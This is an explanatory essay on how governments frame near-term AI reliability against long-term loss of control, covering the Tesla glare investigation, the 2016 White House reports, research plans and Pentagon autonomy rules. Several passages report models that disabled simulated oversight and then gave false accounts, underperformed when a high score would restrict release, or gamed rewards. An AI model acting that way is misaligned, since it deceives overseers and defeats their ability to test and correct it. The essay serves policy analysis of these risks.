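# How governments frame near-term AI safety relative to long-term control concerns

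## What governments mean by AI safety and by the control problem

Governments use the phrase "AI safety" for two different concerns. The first is near-term safety, which is whether AI systems in use now or about to be released, such as diagnostic programs, chatbots and driving software, work reliably and fail safely. The second is the control problem, which is how to keep AI systems under human direction once they are more capable than people. Officials have written about both since at least 2016, when the White House published two reports on AI. By 2026, statutes, government testing institutes and talks between the United States and China addressed both. Some officials wrote about the two as one subject, some kept them separate, and some raised the control problem mainly to set it aside.

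A government text frames AI safety through the problems it names, how it groups them and the remedies it attaches to them. Whether framing then changes rules and budgets is an empirical question that is hard to answer, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

### Near-term safety: a car in the glare

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that the driver must keep supervising. It relies only on cameras to detect the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to recognise when something like sun glare or dust had degraded the camera picture and to warn the driver. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, finished the first stage of an investigation into whether that software works. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026)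 counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect ordinary conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision.

Engineers have standard terms for the checks that should have caught this. The US government defined them for AI in October 2016, in the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Verification establishes that a system meets its formal specification, and validation establishes that it meets its users' real needs. In a hypothetical example, a specification tells the software to raise an alert within half a second of image contrast falling below a set level. Engineers can verify that on a bench with recorded footage. Validation is harder, because they must establish whether a driver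 heading into a low sun at motorway speed gets the warning in time to brake. If contrast turns out to be a poor measure of glare, the software will pass verification but fail validation.

Neither check can cover everything. NITRD explained that a complex environment has too many possible states to test them all, so a system may meet conditions "never considered during its design". Glare is an imperfect example, because Tesla had considered it and built a detector for it, but the detector failed. This kind of surprise is probably more common, and it is worse in one way, because the failed part was supposed to detect failure.

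The remaining element is failure handling, which means detecting, diagnosing, reporting and repairing malfunctions, and stopping the system if need be. In the Tesla case nearly every stage was weak. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the regulator believes that some crashes may have gone unreported as a result. Tesla filed its report on the fatal November 2023 crash in June 2024 and started work on a repair, an update to the detector, the next day. By Tesla's analysis, that update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 the regulator still did not know when Tesla had sent the update out or which cars had it. It moved the case up to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

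The driver of a supervised car is responsible for shutting off the software when necessary, but a warning an instant before impact leaves the driver only nominally in control. Still, nobody investigating these crashes had to ask whether the software would try to keep the driver from taking over, and the control problem begins when people do have to ask that about a system.

### The control problem, and what counts as losing control

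The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition of a scientific survey that governments commissioned, defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. Controlling a self-driving car is simple in principle, though hard in practice. Control might not be simple even in principle if a system were more capable than its overseers and its behaviour worked against their oversight.

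The usual explanation for how people could lose control of an AI system begins with alignment, which means making the system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Bengio described two ways alignment can fail. In goal misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing. Researchers trained a system to summarise texts using ratings from people who had little time to check the summaries. The summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and included invented quotations that the raters thought were real. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program for picking up a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the program kept heading for the old spot.

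Neither program was dangerous. The worry is that escaping an overseer would help a system achieve most goals, because the overseer might interfere. A machine whose sole goal is to fetch coffee has reason to make itself hard to switch off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Some mathematical models support this reasoning for sufficiently capable goal-directed systems. Bengio acknowledged that some of the key models rely on the false assumption that every way of generalising from training is equally likely, and that nobody can directly observe a "goal" inside a general-purpose model. The argument is a reason to fear wrong goals in very capable systems, but it doesn't show how often training would produce them.

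Loss of control also depends on what a system can do. The 2025 edition listed ten abilities that might, in some combination, let a system undermine control, including deception, long-range planning, detecting when it is being tested, and copying itself to other machines. These terms describe behaviour and do not imply that the system has experiences. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cut the list to seven, dropping offensive hacking, general research and the development of other AI systems. They reported laboratory cases in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the full combination of abilities. They also reported that the length of task an agent could manage had been doubling about every seven months,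 so that judgement could be relied on only for a short time.

One of these findings reaches back into near-term safety. Models had begun to recognise test prompts as tests, and in some experiments scored lower when told that a high score would restrict their release. Verification and validation both rest on the assumption that behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use. Tesla's software does not drive better because a regulator is watching. (Carmakers have been known to write software that does something of the kind, but then a person wrote it.)

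All of this concerns active loss of control, in which the system's behaviour undermines oversight. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising oversight, either because they delegate decisions that are too fast or opaque to check or because they trust the machine. Competitors who delegate more put pressure on others to do the same. A driver who has stopped watching the road is a small example. Bengio explained both kinds in the main text of the 2025 edition, with a diagram, and noted that little research existed on the passive kind. The 2026 edition reduced the discussion of passive loss of control to a footnote that referred readers to a later chapter on human autonomy.

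The definition of loss of control also changed. In 2025 it meant AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In 2026 it meant that regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The test shifted from whether anyone knows how to regain control to how much would be lost in doing so. If engineers could remove a runaway system only by switching off half the world's data centres for a month, they would have a clear path, so the 2025 wording arguably excludes the case, but the 2026 wording includes it.

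A third change, which probably matters more to a ministry, is that Bengio and colleagues added the setting to the requirements for active loss of control. The 2025 edition named two: the capabilities and their use against oversight. The setting covers how critical the systems are that the AI touches, what access it has, and what it has permission to do. A legislature can decide whether a model may run a power grid unattended, though it can't do much about what a neural network learns.

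Other definitions in official use are looser or tighter than these. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, went through a good many and found no agreement on how capable the system must be or on whether the loss must be permanent. Trying a few of them on the glare crashes shows how far apart they are. Neither edition of the scientific survey would count the crashes as loss of control. Nor, in all likelihood, would the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which speaks of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"; Tesla can still rewrite its software. But a US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 starts its definition with a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read alone, that clause might well catch a detector that fails to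 detect. (The definition ends with a phrase about harm to humanity, and it is not obvious whether the phrase governs the whole list.)

Safety engineers in one established tradition would go further and count the crashes as loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that treats every accident as a loss of control, in which a controller failed to keep a system within safe bounds. On that view, a missed warning and a runaway superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability, differ only in scale. The idea is attractive to a regulator with long experience of cars and aircraft. However, Barrett and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether the method would carry over to AI at least as capable as people, and that there can be no evidence yet.

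Stix and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that officials will raise the alarm over small events and then dismiss large ones. They propose three grades, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop: "deviation" for harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for the permanent and most extreme case, human extinction. They also point out that a malfunction in a system with enough access could cause loss of control without any misalignment, so reliability would remain a concern even if alignment were completely solved.

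### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Researchers were arguing about these two concerns before most governments took them up. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described a field divided into "presentists" and "futurists". Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could shape long-term outcomes, and that people working on today's problems could use the forecasting done by those focused on the long term. This is a good reason for researchers to read one another's work. It doesn't follow that a government does better by putting both concerns in one document, and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh don't try to show that.

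Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" have no single meaning. The labels combine four distinctions: how advanced the AI system is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree. Writers switch between them, sometimes within a single definition. One policy guide defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by the capability of the system. That leaves no obvious place for a present-day system with very long-lasting effects, such as one that entrenches an inequality for generations.

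The confusion has led people to argue about different questions. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data showing that experts did not expect it soon. Two defenders of the warnings replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was over whether work on the problem today is important and likely to achieve anything. Governments have shown the same confusion. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that in 2016 the White House wrote of the "long-term concerns" of general AI (AGI, AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks) as though distance in time and level of capability were the same property.

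Their four distinctions leave out a fifth that matters at least as much for policy: whether the harm comes from misuse, where people deliberately use an AI system to do damage, or from the system's own malfunction. Bengio and colleagues, with Prunkl as one of two lead writers, arrange their chapters largely on this basis. Reliability and loss of control are both under "malfunctions", weapons and fraud are under "malicious use", and no chapter is called near-term or long-term. Comparing four harms on all five distinctions shows how poorly the labels "near-term" and "long-term" fit.

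| Harm | AI system | Timing | Certainty | Severity | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A car crashes after missing the glare | In use | Happening | Documented | A few people per crash | Malfunction |
| A novice gets real help with a biological weapon | In use | Possibly soon | Developers could not rule it out in 2025 | Possibly mass death | Misuse |
| People stop checking the decisions they delegate | Present systems or somewhat better | Gradual | Little studied | Potentially very wide | Neither, quite |
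| A system evades oversight and nobody can stop it | Well beyond those of early 2026 | Unknown | Experts disagree sharply | Up to extinction | Malfunction, or somebody's instruction |

Only the top and bottom rows match the labels. The biological weapon case is near-term and extremely severe, and it involves no failure of reliability, since the model would be doing what its user asked.

### Four ways to relate the two concerns

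Governments have nonetheless had to put the two concerns into some relation, and there are four main ways of doing it.

An official text can defer the control problem by acknowledging it without requiring anyone in particular to act on it by a particular date. Such texts usually say that general AI is a long way off. They leave the problem to researchers or call for it to be monitored, and direct their practical measures at present systems.

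Governments can also treat near-term safety and long-term control as a continuum. In this view, the methods that make today's systems dependable, such as testing, monitoring and a working off switch, are early forms of the methods that will keep later systems under control. NITRD did something like this in 2016 when it put verification and long-term "value-alignment" under one research strategy. This approach depends on whether the methods scale, and the best reason so far to doubt that they do is that some models can detect when they are being tested.

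Separating AI by type of system avoids that question. Lawmakers write one set of rules for AI in cars, hospitals and hiring, and another for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The second set covers loss of control. This division is easy to administer and lets each regulator work within its expertise, but it causes problems when a system falls under both sets, as when a hospital uses a frontier model.

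Finally, governments can replace both with a security frame, which focuses on threats to the state and its citizens from hostile governments, cyberattacks and weapons. Loss of control can still fit this frame. Stix and colleagues make it fit by borrowing the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify an event of national importance. Reliability fits less well, since nine crashes and one death fall far below any such threshold and would count as "deviation" at most on their scale.

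One document can do more than one of these things, and it can combine the two concerns without a theory of how they relate. The paper *Bridging the gap* recommends that the two camps borrow the legal notion of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure but not on the reasons for it. A testing requirement is a natural candidate for such an agreement. When both concerns appear in one paragraph of a communiqué, a bargain between delegations may explain it better than a shared view.

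### What would show that a framing mattered

The research discussed here does not establish that official language shapes policy, though some scholarship encourages that assumption. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that competing pictures of AI risk can narrow the options that governments take seriously, and they draw on earlier work holding that such pictures shape agendas and funding. Their argument rests on a close reading of three manifesto-like texts, written by an institute that warns of extinction, an investor who wants faster development and critics of present-day harms. The reading helps explain how a framing works within a text, but it doesn't trace any of the three into a law or a budget, and the paper concludes only that these narratives have the potential to enter policy. Survey experiments on public concern don't show whether framing affects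 policy either, since they measure what citizens worry about rather than what ministries do.

Better evidence would come from agency mandates, budgets, legal duties and the tests that public laboratories run. A mandate sets out what an agency's staff must work on, though it can list two concerns and the staff can pursue only one. Budgets are harder to fake, provided that they separate money for reliability from money for control instead of combining them in a single line for "AI safety". Legal duties are the most exact because they specify who must test or report, by when, and at what penalty. Checking whether a driver gets a warning in time takes different equipment and people from checking whether a model behaves differently under observation, so a laboratory's equipment and staff give some indication of which it tests.

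A fatal accident or a change of government can prompt new language and new spending at the same time, making the language look like the cause of the spending. The most informative cases are those in which only one of them changes. If a government renames an institute and its scientists keep running the same tests, the framing had little effect. It may have had a considerable effect if the tests change while staff and funding stay the same.

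## The 2016 White House reports

In October 2016 the White House published two documents on AI. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report, deferred the control problem. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* gave it a brief place on the research agenda. The documents also gave a short argument for this approach.

### Workshops and a call for comments

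The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, announced the project in May 2016. Between 24 May and 7 July it held five public workshops with universities and other partners, which more than 2,000 people attended in person. The National Science and Technology Council, through which federal agencies coordinate science policy, formed a subcommittee on AI that wrote the policy report.

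Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted the workshop on safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June. Andrew Moore, the university's dean of computer science, argued there that extensive testing was the best protection against opaque AI systems. He said developers should write a long list of bad outcomes and build specialised tests to rule them out. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council's policy report, pairs his argument with the case of a photo-captioning program that scored well in testing but labelled some pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla". Moore's method would have caught this fault only if someone had thought to list it.

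Another speaker was Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses an imaginary cleaning robot as its example. If its designers reward the robot for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision to avoid seeing any. If it learned to clean on factory floors, its habits might be dangerous in an office. It can't ask about every object before throwing it away, so it needs a way to act well on limited information. These problems can arise even if the robot isn't very clever, and they would probably get worse if it were cleverer. The example let officials discuss the control problem without discussing superintelligence.

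OSTP also invited written comments through its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which covered eleven topics, including safety and control. Respondents had less than four weeks, until 22 July, and a limit of 2,000 words. In September, Felten and Lyons (2016), two OSTP officials working on the project, released the 161 responses, which came from companies, academics, non-profit groups and private individuals.

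### Divided about the danger, agreed about regulation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had brought the control problem to a wide audience, replied to OSTP for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He warned that accidents with sufficiently advanced systems could pose serious risks to society, but he called regulation on these grounds "extremely premature and undesirable" because AI was not nearly powerful enough and might not be for decades.

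Bostrom wanted money for technical research and listed four topics he thought were ready for it. Scalable oversight means keeping a learning system on course when human feedback becomes rare. Work on interruptibility aims to remove a system's incentive to resist a shutdown, the problem with the coffee-fetching machine. Work on reward hacking aims to stop systems from taking destructive shortcuts to a reward. Value learning means inferring what people want without asking them, even when they are not perfectly rational.

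A committee of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society with more than 3,000 members, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. But unlike Bostrom, the AAAI raised the possibility of restrictions. It suggested that government consider whether to limit the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. Its example was high-speed financial trading, where firms had already raced one another to make decisions as quickly as possible.

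The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, dismissed fears of "rogue AI" on the ground that they assume machines can become sentient. Nate Soares argued otherwise in his response for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the control problem. In the excerpt in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, he explained that the worry was about systems that pursue their programmed goals too well when those goals are not the intended ones, and had little to do with machine consciousness. Soares had the stronger argument, since the game program that kept heading for the coin's old spot did so without being conscious.

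The Niskanen Center, a think tank, lobbied officials over how they framed AI risk. It urged them to avoid "hyperbolic hypothetical doomsday scenarios", which it said would invite reckless regulation, and to intervene only once harm became a realistic prospect. It offered no evidence that official language has this effect.

The Council reported a general consensus among respondents that broad regulation of AI would be inadvisable "at this time". Bostrom, Soares, the Chamber and the Niskanen Center all opposed it. Bostrom, Soares, the AAAI and the Chamber all wanted the government to support safety research, though they had different research in mind. One respondent proposed that at least 5 per cent of AI funding go to robustness, interpretability, value alignment and safety. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, so 5 per cent would have been roughly $55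 million a year. The Council recommended a steady increase in AI research funding but did not set a share for safety.

This agreement probably lies behind the policy report's central claim. People who feared superintelligence and people who ridiculed that fear had sent in nearly the same requests, so an official reading them could reasonably conclude that the dispute made no practical difference. But Bostrom had opposed regulation because he thought the danger was probably far off, and that reason would no longer apply once the danger seemed close.

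### The argument for deferral

The National Science and Technology Council started from the view, which it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It saw "a broad chasm" between general AI and the narrow AI of 2016, which handled particular tasks such as translation or image recognition. The covering letter said machines were "very unlikely" to match human intelligence within 20 years.

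The Council's next premise was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. This is convenient for officials because it means they don't need to decide who is right about superintelligence.

The Council also held that the best way to build capacity for handling speculative long-term risks was to tackle the less extreme risks already visible, such as those to security, privacy and safety, while investing in some research on longer-term capabilities. This assumes that governments would learn things from present risks that help with later ones, which could be false even if the other two premises were true. For example, a government might become very good at protecting medical records without learning anything about how to stop a system that evades oversight.

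The Council concluded from these premises that long-term concerns should have "little impact on current policy". It accepted that some attention to harmful superintelligence was prudent, but did not accept that these concerns should be the main driver of policy.

President Barack Obama reasoned similarly in an interview with the magazine *Wired* that MIRI quoted. He said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", and he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He also saw "some prudence" in developing benchmarks that would show when general intelligence was approaching. If it was coming over three or five decades, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". The Council's argument also depends on somebody noticing in time, but Obama made that assumption explicit.

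### Are the policies really the same?

Simple algebra shows how much the claim about policy depends on the claim about time. Suppose a policy costs *C* and prevents near-term harm worth *N*. If the fears are false, the government should adopt it when *N* is greater than *C*. If the fears are true, the policy also prevents long-term harm worth *L*, but the government could adopt it later and still get part of that benefit. If waiting loses a share *d* of *L*, the government should act now when *N* + *dL* is greater than *C*.

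The two tests give different answers only for policies whose cost falls between *N* and *N* + *dL*. If general AI is fifty years away, *d* is close to zero for most policies, so that range nearly disappears and the Council is right. If general AI is five years away and a policy takes four years to set up, waiting loses most of the benefit, and the range may be very wide. Basic research can take decades to produce results, so *d* is substantial even when the danger is remote, which would explain why the Council made an exception for it.

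Applying the test to particular policies requires judgement, and others might fill in some of these cells differently.

| Policy | Fears false | Fears true, general AI decades away | Fears true, general AI a few years away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification research | Justified by cars, aircraft and medical software | Justified | Justified |
| Incident reporting | Justified, since regulators need failure data | Justified | Justified, and should cover events inside laboratories |
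| Pre-release testing | Justified, for reliability | Justified, for reliability | Justified, and should also look for deception |
| Containment during tests | Ordinary computer security will do | Worth researching | Justified |
| Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards | Justified only against misuse | Watch for milestones | Justified |
| Limits on the pace of development | Not justified, since they delay benefits | Not yet justified | Arguable, and depends on whether rivals would comply |

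Verification research, incident reporting and pre-release testing make sense whether or not the fears about general AI are true, and however soon the danger might arrive. But what these policies involve changes as general AI gets closer. Pre-release testing, for example, could mean testing how a system handles glare or testing it for deception. The case for containment, thresholds and limits on pace depends on whether the fears are true and how soon the danger might arrive. This second group also includes the measures that AI companies would be most likely to resist.

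Another six policies would have produced a different score. Most of the Council's own recommendations, such as those on open data, air traffic control and training more AI specialists, would pass easily. The AAAI's idea of limiting the speed of automated decisions would also pass, since runaway trading is reason enough to consider it. So the Council's claim was close to true of the policies under discussion in 2016, but it is much less true of policies that people would propose only if they took the fears seriously.

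Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had already asked the government to require transparency about the purpose and workings of all advanced AI. He also wanted research on how to find hidden systems, for instance through their use of energy, chips and network bandwidth. After the report came out, Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected that the Council had repeated a comparison between AI and mobile computing. He thought AI was better compared to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain, and he suspected that the officials knew this but did not want to alarm anyone.

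In Hibbard's view, this underestimate led directly to weak recommendations. The Council asked for transparency in certain systems that state and local governments buy with federal money. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know about every advanced system, and the government to search for concealed ones as it does for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He granted that openness about how AI works could help wrongdoers build harmful systems, but he replied that respectable companies may also hide wrongdoing in software protected as a trade secret, as the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed.

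Hibbard gives little support for his view of how large AI's impact will be. He argues that technology will inevitably build better minds because minds have a physical basis, but this doesn't establish when. His proposal is still a good counterexample to the Council's claim. Nobody would set up inspections modeled on weapons control for a technology comparable to the smartphone, but they might be sensible for one comparable to the human brain.

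### The timing premise ten years later

The evidence that general AI was decades away was weaker than the National Science and Technology Council's summary suggested. In a footnote, the Council said expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. Elsewhere it cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought general AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, 24 years away. These estimates are hard to reconcile with a consensus that general AI was "at least decades" away, and even harder to reconcile with the claim that it was "very unlikely" within 20 years.

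The Council also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead to be "rarely better than coin-flips", and used the poor record of AI forecasting to warn against excessive optimism about progress. But a forecast that something will *not* happen for decades is also long-range, so the same distrust should apply to it.

The Council asked researchers at the workshops what milestones might show that general AI was approaching. Some suggested success at broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot doing all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others would look for a single method that did the work of several. The most common technical suggestion was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to others. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry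 in Russian.

As of late 2026, no robot cleans a house as well as a person can. Ordinary products now meet the other two milestones. A single chatbot can translate between dozens of languages, write the Russian poem, debug a program and describe a photograph, all using one family of methods. Researchers still disagree about how close this is to general AI. If the length of the tasks an agent can manage kept doubling about every seven months, it grew by a factor of about 2.7 between February and December 2026.

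The forecast in the covering letter runs until 2036, so it has not been proven wrong, but it has lost its support. The Council relied on the chasm between narrow and general AI and on the "little headway" that researchers had made in crossing it, and nobody could describe the field that way now. The argument for deferral can fail even if nobody proves that general AI is close, because it depends on officials being confident that waiting carries little risk. In late 2026 they have no good basis for that confidence.

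Sceptics can fairly object that if *L* is as large as human extinction, even a tiny chance of general AI arriving soon would justify almost any precaution, which makes the argument suspect. The Niskanen Center made a version of this objection when it called it irrational to weigh "nightmares about costs" against benefits that had already begun to arrive. The objection has force against strict limits on the pace of development, but much less against containment during tests, which is a comparatively small burden.

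Deferral also requires someone to keep checking whether it is still justified. The Council recommended that its AI subcommittee monitor milestones and report to senior officials. It also recommended that companies tell the government when milestones might be near, but this was voluntary. The subcommittee's charter ran only from May 2016 to July 2017, a short time to monitor something the Council expected to take decades. The Council also noted that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

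The evidence since 2016 for the premise about capacity is also mixed. That year the Council observed that airlines shared data on incidents but carmakers had no comparable system, and it recommended more data-sharing in road transport. Ten years later the federal road-safety regulator still suspected that some of Tesla's crashes in poor visibility had gone unreported. One investigation is not conclusive, but it suggests that putting long-term risks second did not guarantee that the government would deal with near-term ones.

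### Strategy 4 of the research plan

NITRD, the federal computing-research programme, drew up the companion plan between June and October 2016. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, led the task force. They were told to focus on research that industry was unlikely to fund. The plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016), sets out seven strategies, the fourth of which is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems.

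Strategy 4 begins with four sources of difficulty, for which the task force cited a 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems. The first is a complex environment, with more possible states than anyone can test. The second is emergent behaviour, in which a system that keeps learning after release may behave in ways nobody could have predicted. This undermines pre-release testing, which covers only the system as it was when tested. The third is goal misspecification, in which the goals programmers write down differ from the ones they intended. The fourth is human-machine interaction, because a system's safety can depend on how people respond to it, and different people respond differently.

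The task force did not sort these into near-term and long-term problems, and it would have been hard to do so. Goal misspecification can affect a robot vacuum cleaner or a superintelligence. Recoverability also matters for both. The task force associated trusted systems with being "recoverable", meaning that the user can take back control when desired, and gave the manual controls of a vehicle as an example. Making a car recoverable is a matter of good design, but the control problem is how to do this for a system more capable than its user.

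The plan then calls for new methods of dealing with malfunctions in three steps: assessment, diagnosis and repair. If a delivery drone starts drifting to the left, assessment establishes that it is malfunctioning. Diagnosis finds the cause, which might be ice on a sensor or something the drone has wrongly learned since its release. Repair adjusts the system to correct the fault. The task force wanted machines that must operate alone for long periods to be able to carry out all three steps on themselves.

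NASA already had a working example of the assessment step. Its Inductive Monitoring System, developed in 2003, used data to detect anomalies in equipment on the space shuttle and the International Space Station. Lockheed Martin later spent $70,000 testing a version on a military transport plane. It almost immediately recovered ten times as much through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays, which suggests that near-term safety research can pay for itself.

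A drone that rewrites its own flight software to correct a drift has slightly modified itself. In the two-sentence paragraph that closes Strategy 4, the task force considered systems that might eventually be capable of "recursive self-improvement", making substantial changes to their own software without human programmers. It called for four kinds of research to keep such systems safe.

Self-monitoring architectures would check that a system's behaviour stayed consistent with its designers' original goals. But if the designers had misspecified those goals, as the same strategy warns a few pages earlier that they may, the monitor would preserve the mistake. The task force also wanted "value frameworks" that were provably resistant to self-modification, which would make the problem worse, because developers can't correct a system whose values nothing can change. Bostrom's work on interruptibility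 instead favours systems that accept human interference.

Confinement would delay a system's release to give people time to evaluate it. But evaluators must also be able to learn from what they see, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Value learning comes closest to addressing the underlying problem. If a system could infer its users' values, goals or intentions, programmers would not have to specify them correctly. The system would still have to infer them from people who make mistakes and disagree with one another.

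The research topics in the paragraph remain relevant, but it gave the government little direction because it named no agency, sum of money or date. The plan ended with two recommendations, for a framework to coordinate research spending and a study of the AI workforce. Federal agencies later funded research on several of the paragraph's themes, though it did not require them to.

MIRI still called the outcome "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI reasonable, and it singled out the advice to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. It had itself advised against broad regulation and in favour of technical research, so it received much of what it had asked for, even though officials had written that fears of superintelligence should have little impact on policy. MIRI hoped the reports would lead to a deeper and more sustained conversation among researchers.

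### The plan in 2019, 2023 and 2025

The government revised the plan twice. NITRD (2018) asked for public comments that autumn before the first update. *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) places value alignment under the strategy for collaboration between people and AI, which officials had updated to give more attention to the future of work. It describes building ethics and value alignment into systems as "an open research area", alongside remarks on explainability and fairness. Alignment here mostly means making AI work well with people, which is very different from keeping control of a system that rewrites itself, although the same term is used for both.

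The second update, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), reaffirmed eight strategies and added a ninth, on international collaboration. It put more emphasis on people's rights and safety and on new approaches to reducing AI's risks. But officials can reaffirm a strategy through two revisions without deciding how much to spend on confinement or value learning.

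In April 2025, under a new administration, the government set out to replace the plan with one that would cover the next three to five years. In the notice in NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), it asked how to rewrite the plan to secure the country's position as "the unrivaled world leader in AI".

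## Military testing rules and public research funding

Strategy 4 of the 2016 research plan called for dependable AI but did not require any agency to act. Four years earlier, the US Department of Defense had adopted binding rules for one kind of system, weapons that choose their own targets. Public agencies have also funded research on how to test systems that learn and, more recently, on the control problem.

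### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It sets guidelines to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target.

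The department defines failure broadly, including coding errors, operator mistakes, enemy decoys, jamming, and unanticipated battlefield situations. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. The department explicitly rules out achieving safety with a weapon that never fires.

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through verification and validation, followed by tests in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which the research plan also listed as a difficulty. After the first operational tests, they must check that later software changes have not degraded critical safety features. These rules suit a weapon that changes through occasional updates better than one that keeps learning in the field.

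The directive also makes approval depend on how a weapon handles failure. Suppose a commander sends a drone to find and destroy a radar within a given area in the next half hour. If the drone can't finish within those limits, it must break off or get further input from its operator. Operators need clear procedures for deactivating functions, and tests must show, before the weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

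None of these provisions covers a weapon whose own behaviour interferes with shutting it off. The department treats stopping a weapon as a matter of good interfaces and protection against enemy tampering, which is reasonable for a missile. But the directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities or to any system that isn't a weapon, so it doesn't cover a general-purpose model that breaks into computer networks or helps plan a military campaign. People who worry about loss of control worry mostly about such models.

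The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve each strike, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though people often think it does. For some autonomous weapons, it requires senior officials to approve the project before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision are exempt from this review. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules.

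The 2023 revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24. It added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on development, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. It is hard to tell how much the rules constrain anyone. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process. Outsiders can't count the projects that officials rejected or sent back for more testing.

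### The revision ordered in 2026

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the date of the Pentagon directive's latest update. On 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered a new update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, observes in *Defining Autonomy* that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The deadline was 3 September. No new text had been reported by early December, though the Pentagon could have finished one without publicising it.

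In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump requires national-security agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one also does so outside the intended conditions. A system is controllable if people can monitor it and take corrective action. It is steerable if they can influence its internal workings so that it pursues chosen objectives, which is nearly a definition of alignment. The memorandum combines the four properties in a single requirement, so it treats near-term safety and control as a continuum, without mentioning superintelligence.

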